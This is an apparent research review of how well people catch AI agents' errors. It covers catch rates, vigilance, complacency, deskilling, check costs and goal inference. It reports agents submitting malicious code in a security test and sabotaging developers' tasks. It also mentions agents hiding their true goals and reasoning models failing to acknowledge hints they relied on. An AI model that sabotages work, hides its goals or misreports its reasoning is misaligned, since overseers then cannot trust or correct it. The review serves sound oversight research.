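| Box ticked in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The averages are 33% alone and 54% while supervising. Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people, so the ranking of the designs could easily change in a larger study.

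The supervisors succeeded partly because they were cautious. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as moving on without scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided some tricks they had not identified. Stopping had no downside for them in the experiment, but a person who stops a real agent still has to get the job done.

Participants also seem to have noticed manipulative design slightly less often when supervising Operator. When asked after each task, they reported noticing none in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of solo tasks. Several had looked only at the product or tab that Operator chose. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Operator has changed since these tests, but people probably still tend to look where an agent is looking.

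### Errors people caught in real work

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually full records of supervision in real work. One scientist supervised a team of agents for more than 50 active hours across three experiments on films of tiny crystals at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A lead agent assigned work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The researchers kept every message and used AI models to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

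The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' corrected errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Agents caught the rest. These totals leave out any errors that everybody missed, so the scientist's share of all errors could be lower. It is also hard to tell from these figures how many errors the scientist would have found alone, since an agent may often have caught them first.

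In the third experiment, the team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and a specialist agent then found and corrected the fault in the program. In another case, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of crystal packing. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist could see when a plot made no physical sense. Agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was out by a factor of ten.

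In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Such vigilance may be rare. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% missed deliberate sabotage by their agent during a coding task of about five hours, and 56% accepted it despite a warning from an automated monitor.

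### Why the rates differ

Two further experiments help to explain the spread, although neither had people supervise an agent at work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true at a certain point in a program. Although looking for errors was their only task, they identified just 49% of the incorrect assertions, compared with 74% of the correct ones. They were about equally confident in both cases.

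Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, had managers in human resources and finance review the same five documents, which contained planted errors. Some managers read that an "AI tool" had produced the drafts, and others that an "AI employee" had. Among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, the "employee" label lowered the share of errors caught by 7 percentage points, or 16%, which implies a fall from about 44% to 37%. The label had no significant average effect across the whole sample, and these figures come from a preliminary draft, so the effect needs confirmation.

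| Study | Error | What the person saw | Share caught or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous command | One approval prompt among many | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent error in a short function | Finished code that they could test | 39% |
| Wiles and colleagues | Errors in a business document | A draft labelled as an AI tool's work | About 44% |
| Kaufman and Murali | Incorrect assertion | One assertion to judge | 49% |
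| Tang and colleagues | Manipulative web design | A recording of an agent that asks first | 25% to 82% |

Supervisors caught the most obvious error at the lowest rate. Anthropic's testers needed almost no skill to judge the dangerous command, so most of them probably didn't take it in or didn't care about it in a test environment. Kaufman and Murali's programmers, by contrast, considered each assertion but judged it wrongly. A clearer warning might have helped the testers, but it would not have helped the programmers judge whether an assertion was right.

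How often supervisors catch an agent's errors depends on the type of error, even with the same agent and interface. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 9 of 12 participants caught the error with refunds, but only 1 of 12 caught a wrong comparison sign that merged back-to-back classes into one. Suppose an agent makes only these two kinds of error, and its supervisor catches 75% of the first and 8% of the second. If four in five errors are of the first kind, the supervisor catches 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 8%, or about 62%, of all errors. If four in five are of the second kind, an equally careful supervisor catches about 21%.

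If agents improve by no longer making the errors that are easy to spot, supervisors will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even though there are fewer errors in total.

Most published cases already involve errors that look right. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported failures, puts 114 of 152 incidents with less autonomous agents in this category. In one, an agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds applications, reversed a login check so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The fault reached more than 170 released applications. Errors that look right probably make up a smaller share of all errors than of reported incidents, because an error caught early seldom becomes an incident.

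Supervisors catch more errors when they have expertise in the work itself. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners caught 16.7% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Professional knowledge does not guarantee that people will correct an AI system's errors. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed that an AI system had given it.

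None of these experiments varied the stakes. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and the users described checking important work more closely and letting more through when they were in a hurry. People may well behave this way, but nobody knows how much the catch rate rises when a mistake would mean losing a week's work or a customer's data.

How often people catch errors also depends on what they see and what they have to decide. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Neither figure measures how often users catch errors, because most of the actions were probably safe and users may reject a plan because they changed their minds. Still, users who reject that many plans are evidently reading them. Showing people more does not always help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant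 Oversight* (2026) reports Microsoft's studies of traces, in which people found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate.

An organisation that needs a catch rate for its own supervisors will therefore have to measure it, by testing the usual reviewers on errors its agents actually make. For approvals, it can do this safely with Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt. For finished work, it would have to plant silent errors in a copy and make sure the copy was never used.

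## Why supervisors miss errors

Supervisors can miss an error because they aren't paying attention, as most of Anthropic's testers probably weren't, or because they hold a mistaken belief, as Kaufman and Murali's programmers did. Human-factors researchers have studied both problems since the 1940s, mostly in people monitoring radar screens, aircraft and power plants.

### Attention fades during a long watch

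During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed signs of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested people on a simplified version of the task in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, they watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double jump, which happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

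Researchers have since found the same decline in people who look for intrusions into computer networks, operate partly automated trains and supervise industrial processes. Some think it happens because sustained attention is hard work and uses up a limited capacity, while others think monotony lets the mind wander.

A supervisor who watches an agent's steps for an hour is much like Mackworth's watchers, since almost nothing on the screen calls for a response. But few people supervise agents this way. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched a run at all. Fading attention also can't explain most of what Anthropic's testers missed, because their catch rate was already low early in a session.

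### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After many images without a tool, people stop each search sooner and become more inclined to answer that nothing is there.

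When errors are rare, people can catch a smaller share of them and still miss fewer in total. Someone who searches 1,000 images containing 500 tools and misses 7% of the tools overlooks 35, but if the images contain only 10 tools, even a 30% miss rate means overlooking just 3. The same may hold for a supervisor whose agent errs less and less often, which is an improvement unless the remaining errors are the serious ones.

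Some of these misses may happen because people answer before they notice the target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their previous answer, and the effect of rarity disappeared. Their volunteers had apparently got into the habit of pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. In later experiments with harder images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. By analogy, a few seconds to withdraw an approval might help a supervisor who clicks "allow" out of habit and then sees what the command was. It would not help the scientist who reads two identical file names and believes that one file is a duplicate.

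### Complacency toward steady automation

Supervisors usually have several tasks, unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had only one. In the standard experiment on complacency, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people did three tasks in a simple flight simulator over four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. Their third task was to catch the faults that the system missed.

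*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a smaller version of the experiment, with 24 people, in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half the people, the automation caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. People with alternating automation soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with constant automation stayed well below that. In the 1993 experiment, the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes.

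To the researchers' surprise, people whose automation always caught 9 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute period were no more alert than those whose automation always caught 14, although they had seven missed faults to deal with instead of two. The automation's consistency seems to have reduced their alertness more than its accuracy did. The 1992 report attributes this to people forming a view of a device early on and not revising it while the device keeps behaving the same way. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who were used to consistent automation improved but did not catch up with the others.

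In a second experiment reported in 1993, people only had to monitor the gauges. They detected faults very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. So the people in the first experiment could have caught the faults but were attending to something else. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

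The word "complacency" may be a little harsh on the participants. The researchers told them to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed. Participants who ignored the gauges were following half of their instructions, and they lost little by it because an uncaught fault corrected itself after ten seconds.

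People usually delegate to an AI agent so that they can work on something else, so supervision competes with another task from the start. Zhang and colleagues found, when they repeated their tests, that agents also tend to behave consistently within one kind of task but differently in the next. A supervisor can watch an agent tidy twenty folders correctly, conclude that it is reliable, and be looking elsewhere when it reaches the folder with the hand-typed corrections.

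People may also check less when they don't have to justify their decisions. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, who imagined themselves in jobs such as handling refunds or warranty claims with an AI system's help. In the first experiment, participants checked four AI-written posts against a clothing shop's details. Two posts contained errors, one saying that the shop was open round the clock and the other that delivery was free on every order. Half the participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The rest read that they were responsible only for basic verification and that no manager would look at their work.

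Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a complacency questionnaire. Each extra point on that questionnaire was associated with about 75% higher odds of accepting the first wrong post and 60% higher odds of accepting the second, but made no difference to whether participants accepted the correct posts. The link from accountability through complacency to acceptance is weak, however. Feeling one point less accountable was associated with 0.30 points more complacency, which implies only about 18% higher odds of accepting the first wrong post. Apart from this indirect link, accountability had no significant effect on what participants accepted.

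Le and Kunz's regressions use how accountable people said they felt, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more. The instructions also differed in how much checking they asked for, so some of the "complacent" participants were doing what they had read was their job. In one later experiment, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the work was both complex and heavy, which fits the finding about competing tasks. Reviewers can complete a review procedure by just clicking through it, and in another later experiment, complacent participants were more inclined to rely on wrong output if their employer would judge them on following the procedure, but not if it would judge them on the result.

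### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the automation gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice although better evidence is available. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both among students in a simulated cockpit with accurate gauges, some of whom also had an imperfect computer aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors around 55% of the time, even though the information they needed was on display.

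Both forms of error occur in the project folder. The scientist makes an error of omission by skipping the trace because the summary lists no problems, and an error of commission by opening the trace, seeing the deletion and accepting it because the agent labelled the file a duplicate. A warning light might prevent the first error, but in the second the scientist has already looked, and would have to compare the two files to discover that the label was wrong.

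The experiment with Greek teachers that Monash Business School described concerns errors of commission. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a pupil's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers hardly needed their expertise to see that the grade was off. In the harsh version, four answers were right and a fair grade was 8; in the lenient version, one was right and a fair grade was 2. The experiment attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then entered their own grade.

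Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade remained from the fair one, not how many teachers made a correction. In the harsh version, teachers' grades were off by an average of 1.4 points when the grade they were shown was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 points when it was labeled as an AI system's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap attributable to the label was 0.3 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference.

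The grade was initially wrong by 3 points, so the average teacher left roughly half of the error in place, whether a colleague or the AI had made it. The AI label added a moderate effect, much smaller than the teachers' general tendency to stay near any number already on the page. Lenient grades ended up even further from the fair mark, at 1.8 to 1.9 points away, and for these the teachers deferred to colleagues and AI alike.

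It is less clear why harshness would matter. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people read a strict AI grade as a sign of competence, and they attribute most of the label's effect to perceived ability, based on a statistical analysis. But they asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a grade, and on average the teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both versions. The effect appeared among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, and was close to zero among the others. The uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap, so it is too early to conclude that people who are enthusiastic about technology make worse supervisors.

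Medical training does not seem to make doctors better at noticing an AI system's errors. Digital Health Insights reports experiments in which an AI system misclassified how sensitive patients were to a treatment. In one experiment, the doctors failed to notice that patients recovered just as often without the treatment. Their performance closely resembled that of lay people in an earlier study.

Other experts rely too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and found that their diagnoses did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

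A fact-checking experiment helps to reconcile these results. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI system was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight in their decisions. How carefully people check an AI system's work is evidently separate from how much they trust it. A supervisor may distrust an agent and still barely look at its work. Telling such a supervisor that agents make mistakes would change nothing, because they already think so.

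### Losing the practice that supervision requires

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation also weakens a supervisor's ability to catch errors. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then leave a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill at the task and a sense of the system's current state, and people maintain both by doing the work that is now automated.

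Automation usually fails in unusual conditions, so the person who takes over needs more skill than a manual operator did, but has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need intervention least often, may require the greatest investment in training. She also observed that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned the job by doing it manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

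If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or uses more information, the person cannot check a decision by working it out again and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. The developer who shipped a feature in Go, a language new to him, was in this position.

Experiments from the three decades after 1983 support part of the argument. A meta-analysis combined the results of 18 experiments that compared greater and lesser degrees of automation. It distinguishes four stages at which a machine can help: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation is greater if the machine helps at a later stage or does more within a stage. For example, a medical system that recommends a treatment is more automated than one that only suggests a diagnosis.

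Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the analysis correlates the ranking of the degree of automation with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means that results improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that they worsened with every step. While the automation worked, the average correlation between its degree and performance was +0.51. When it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34. The correlation with situation awareness was −0.29, but the findings were mixed. Of the eleven experiments that measured it, five found a loss, four found no change and two found a gain.

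The damage seems to be greatest when the machine begins to choose actions as well as analyse information. Among experiments that compared systems with and without this ability, the correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This finding is the most relevant to agents, which select and carry out actions. However, the individual results indicate that the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, so the size of the effect is little more than a guess. The direction is plausible, since choosing an action forces a person to think about the situation.

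In these experiments, the automation also stopped when it failed, and everyone knew it had stopped. An agent that has deleted the wrong spreadsheet carries on and reports success. The correlation for performance after a breakdown is therefore more relevant to a developer who has to finish an agent's half-built program than to one who has to notice that a finished program is wrong. The results on situation awareness, though weaker and more mixed, are a better guide to whether the developer will notice.

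None of this research followed people long enough to see skill decline over months, but a study of four Polish hospital centres did. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system to highlight growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

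If the whole fall reflects lost skill, doctors who had worked with the system for a few months were missing about a fifth of the patients they would once have identified. But the examinations were not randomly assigned, so the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors might also have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the system was off, a habit that a reminder could perhaps fix.

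Newcomers risk never acquiring the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone without it. Developers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that a supervisor of coding agents needs most. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations did much better than those who let it write the code. The study covered only a single session, so it can't show how these developers would have compared after a year.

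The World Economic Forum extends Bainbridge's argument to knowledge work with the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any. It asks when the lawyer will lose the ability to notice that someone has left out a clause on purpose, but it offers no measurements. The answer probably depends on how the lawyer reviews, since someone who drafts a clause in their head before reading the agent's version still gets some practice.

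### When checking less is reasonable

Much of this research treats less checking as a fault, but to call a supervisor complacent, one has to show that more checking would have been worth the time and attention. A person who checked everything an agent did might as well do the work, and checking a reliable agent takes attention away from other tasks. The participants who neglected the gauges in Parasuraman's simulator, for example, also had to steer the aircraft.

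A check is worth making when the loss it is expected to prevent is greater than the effort it takes. That expected loss is the probability that the action is wrong, times the probability that the check would reveal the error, times the loss if the error gets through. As an example with invented figures, suppose that a check takes one minute and that all losses are also measured in the supervisor's time.

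| Action | Chance of error | Chance that a check reveals it | Cost if missed | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a draft | 1 in 200 | 50% | 30 minutes | 0.075 minutes |
| Deleting measurements | 1 in 200 | 50% | 40 hours | 6 minutes |
| Deleting measurements, after a hurried glance | 1 in 200 | 5% | 40 hours | 0.6 minutes |
| Deleting measurements, with a much better agent | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 40 hours | 0.12 minutes |

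The supervisor should leave the formatting unchecked. The agent makes errors at the same rate when it deletes measurements, but checking a deletion takes one minute and saves six. With the much better agent, even deletions don't justify a minute each. A supervisor who approves them without checking is behaving sensibly, although an error will eventually get through and everyone will ask why nobody checked.

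A hurried glance also catches too few errors to be worth the time, which may be part of why people stop reading approval prompts. A person who expects to catch only one error in twenty has little reason to spend an afternoon reading a hundred prompts. The deletion is still dangerous, so it makes sense to find a better check, such as an automatic comparison of the two files, or to keep a backup so that a mistake no longer means losing 40 hours.

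This defence of checking less assumes that the supervisor knows the error rate. When they don't, there is a stronger case that complacency is a real fault. In the second row, a check is worthwhile if the agent errs more often than about once in 1,200 deletions. An agent that errs once in 200 has a 61% chance of completing 100 deletions without an error, so a supervisor who has seen 100 deletions without a problem may wrongly conclude that checking isn't worthwhile. If the errors are silent, the supervisor may see a clean record even when the agent has made several. The supervisor's experience must also come from the same kind of work, which Yue's did not.

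The calculation changes again if somebody else bears the loss. If losing the measurements would set the scientist back 4 hours and a colleague 36, a careful check has an expected saving of 0.6 minutes for the scientist, and skipping it is reasonable from a purely selfish view. The Greek teachers were in a similar position, since in a real school a harsh grade would have hurt the pupil. Where accountability works, it may do so by making the supervisor bear some of the consequences of the colleague's loss.

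## How a person infers an agent's goal from what it does

A supervisor who watches an agent closely and knows the work well can still misjudge an action, because whether an action is right depends on its purpose. The same deletion in the project folder, for example, could serve different goals. People routinely infer each other's goals from behaviour with little effort, but they find it harder with an agent, partly because they share so little with it.

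### Common ground

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the example of two pianists playing a Mozart duet. The pianists have to play the same piece and keep adjusting to each other's tempo and volume. They could not start without common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and believe they share. The scientist could count on a colleague who agreed to clean up the project folder to know that nobody throws away hand-typed corrections, but the agent had only a one-sentence request and the files.

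In 2004, a group of human-factors researchers listed ten challenges for automation that works with people. Four concern the working relationship. A machine should accept shared goals and signal when it can no longer do its part, negotiate over goals when circumstances change, plan with people, and keep the effort of coordination low. Five concern what each side knows about the other. Each should be able to model the other's intentions, be predictable, make its own status and intentions obvious, read the other's signals, and help direct attention to what matters. The last is that people must be able to redirect the machine.

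The researchers had watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander called a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the display did not show who had noticed what. An agent's trace does not show who has read it either, so even if the trace records the deletion, the agent cannot assume the supervisor has seen it.

They also warned that people often predict a teammate's actions by imagining what they would do themselves, and that this works badly with machines. A machine that adapts to its user may even become harder to predict.

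In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduce the demands on a machine to two: it must be observable, so people can see what it is doing and will do next, and directable, so they can easily change its course. Yue could observe her agent but not redirect it, while the scientist could have redirected the agent in the project folder but did not see what it was doing.

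A capable agent doesn't automatically have either property. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Coactive Design* that one party can know another's status only if the other can report it. They want designers to start from what people and machines need from each other, and they criticise Sheridan's supervisory control for aiming at machines that finish the job alone. But Sheridan's cycle includes monitoring and intervening, so the two approaches differ less than Johnson and colleagues suggest.

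### Reasoning backwards from actions

A planner starts from a goal and looks for actions that would reach it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe an observer as doing the reverse, starting from the actions and asking which goal would have produced them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

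P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the probability of those actions if the agent has that goal. Baker and colleagues assume here that an agent usually, but not always, takes an efficient route. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two probabilities for each candidate goal and then scales the results to sum to 1.

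Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to tidy a folder of test files. The supervisor is 90% sure the agent is pursuing that goal, but thinks there is a 10% chance it is trying to free space by deleting anything old. These probabilities are invented.

| Agent's action | Probability if tidying the test folder | Probability if freeing space | Belief in tidying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the test files | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
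| Deletes an old test log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Opens the backups folder | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Deletes the oldest backup | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

For the third action, the products are 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for tidying and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040 for freeing space. The probability that the goal is tidying is therefore 0.018 / 0.058, or about 31%.

The first two actions don't change the supervisor's belief, because they are equally likely under both goals. Even two hundred such actions would leave the belief at 0.90, however reassuring they felt. The first evidence comes one step before the harm, and the agent may take that last step within seconds. Even with this evidence, the chance of an innocent explanation is almost one in three, since the agent may have opened the folder to check that it held a copy of a test file. The supervisor becomes nearly certain only after the backup is gone.

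A supervisor who began 99.9% sure that the agent was tidying would still be 98% sure after it opened the backups folder, and would probably let it continue. A goal that never occurred to the supervisor effectively has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. They showed 16 volunteers short animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked spots, and paused each animation partway to ask how likely each goal was. While the alien was on the shortest path to two of the spots, A and B, the volunteers rated them about equally likely. Once it had passed the obstacle, a single step towards A or B was enough for the volunteers to tell which one was its goal.

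The volunteers also considered what the alien had not done. In some mazes, there was a shortcut to B through a gap in the wall. If the alien walked around the wall instead, the volunteers rated B a less likely goal well before the routes to A and B separated. Supervisors can reason the same way. An agent that leaves a huge, ten-year-old video in place is probably not trying to free up storage space.

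In the model that best matched the volunteers' ratings, the alien could occasionally change its goal. Supervisors should allow for this too, since an agent's working goal can shift when it loses an instruction, as Yue's agent apparently did. If an agent has a 1% chance of switching goals at every step, the supervisor can never be more than 99% sure of the goal behind its next action, however long it has behaved well.

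The volunteers had an easier job than a supervisor, because the screen showed them every possible goal and everything the alien did. A supervisor has to think up the possible goals and guess how an agent would pursue each one.

Planning software can help estimate which goal an agent's actions serve. For each candidate goal, the method in Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* compares the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions with the most efficient plan that does not. The less efficient the plan with the observed actions is by comparison, the less likely it is that those actions served that goal.

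In their example, an agent moves across a grid with six possible destinations. After six moves, its route has added 3.17 to the length of the trip to A but only 0.83 to the trip to C, so C explains the route better. The agent was heading to E, which became clearly the most likely destination only after the eleventh move.

Ramírez and Geffner also counted how many goals tied as the most likely. In one puzzle, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Given a tenth of the agent's actions, the program ranked an average of six words joint first, and given half of them, about two. The right word was always among them. A language model can also be used to infer an agent's goal, but it is limited by the same lack of evidence. In one example in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model was shown an agent stacking one block on another and rated every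 candidate goal equally likely.

### Acting so that others can read the goal

If people would otherwise infer an agent's goal too late, the agent could act in a way that reveals it sooner. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties of a robot's movements. A movement is predictable if it matches what people who know the goal would expect, and legible if people who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

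Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand of two bottles standing close together. Someone who already knew its goal would expect the hand to move in a straight line, but for much of the way that line could lead to either bottle. If the hand swings out to the right first, an onlooker soon knows which bottle it is reaching for.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested this with 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some rated how well the movement matched their expectations. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher the earlier they answered correctly. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored about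 2.5. The type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

In a further experiment, exaggerating the dot's detour made its goal clearer up to a point, after which larger detours brought no further benefit. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most extreme detour were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

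People did not find HERB's straight reach any more predictable than its detour, so the researchers asked five newcomers how they expected it to move and got five different answers. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The mathematics of legibility requires a model of what the observer considers efficient, and that differed for each person here. Supervisors' expectations of a software agent probably vary at least as much, since few of them know how it works.

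A software agent could often make its goal legible by doing the most revealing steps first. For example, an agent that meant to free space could start by searching the whole disk for old files, which it wouldn't need to do just to tidy a test folder. The supervisor would then have a chance to notice the misunderstanding before the agent deleted anything. This is an extrapolation from experiments with arms and dots, which found small effects, so the benefit may be small. It also wouldn't help a supervisor who isn't watching.

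### Designing the surroundings

A designer can also arrange the surroundings so that an agent has to reveal its goal sooner. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps an agent can take on a best route to one goal while those steps could also begin a best route to another. Despite the name, a lower number is better, because the agent has to reveal its goal sooner.

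Their example is an airport hall where passengers come in through one entrance and walk to either the domestic or the international gates. A passenger can take four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the measure is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes everyone turn immediately, which reduces the measure to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either set of gates.

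In the backup example, the agent's first two steps fit both goals, but the first two hundred could fit both if the agent works through a large test folder first. Access rights could take the place of the barrier. If the agent has to request access to either the test folder or the whole disk before it starts, a request for the whole disk reveals the broader goal before the agent touches a file. An agent with the broader goal might still request only the test folder, but then it could not reach the backups.

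The airport's single barrier works only if every passenger takes a shortest route and the observer sees every step. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) relaxes both assumptions. If passengers may stray by up to two steps, the measure rises to 6, and the single barrier no longer lowers it; three barriers are needed to bring it back to 0. If passengers take shortest routes but there are too few sensors, a passenger can take one step unseen, and the measure is 1 even with the barrier.

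AI agents often take roundabout routes, and they may do much of their work inside a script that appears as a single line in the trace. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the method to agents that do not act optimally, including those controlled by a trained neural network. The designer still needs a model of how the agent behaves and a list of the goals it might have. Having both is realistic for an agent that only processes refunds, but much less so for one that can do anything a person could do at a computer.

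The research mostly assumes that the agent ignores the observer. Keren and colleagues also consider agents that deliberately hide their goal by following the best route to a different one for as long as they can. With such an agent, a long stretch of innocent-looking behaviour is even weaker evidence than the table suggests, and restricting what the agent can reach is safer than trying to infer its intentions.

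### Asking the agent

An agent can tell the observer what it is trying to achieve, and many models write out their reasoning before they act. Asking an agent about its goal would be much simpler than inferring it from the agent's actions, if the answers were reliable.

"The agent's goal" can mean the assigned goal, which is what the supervisor asked for; the stated goal, which is what the agent reports pursuing; or the inferred goal, which is the one that best explains its conduct. In the project folder, the scientist assigned a clean-up and the agent's stated goal was to remove duplicates. Its conduct might best fit a goal of keeping one file for each name, regardless of what the file contained. Comparing the assignment with the agent's statement is quick and can reveal a misread request, but it would not have helped here because the statement sounded right.

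An agent may have no single, stable goal that explains everything it does. In principle, an observer who sees everything and can set up any test can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, provided the agent pursues that goal optimally and in the same way in every new setting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. A supervisor should therefore use an inferred goal to predict the agent's next action, and drop it if those predictions fail.

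Researchers often test a model's stated reasons by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before they answer. In that study, the models often acknowledged fewer than 20% of the hints they had used.

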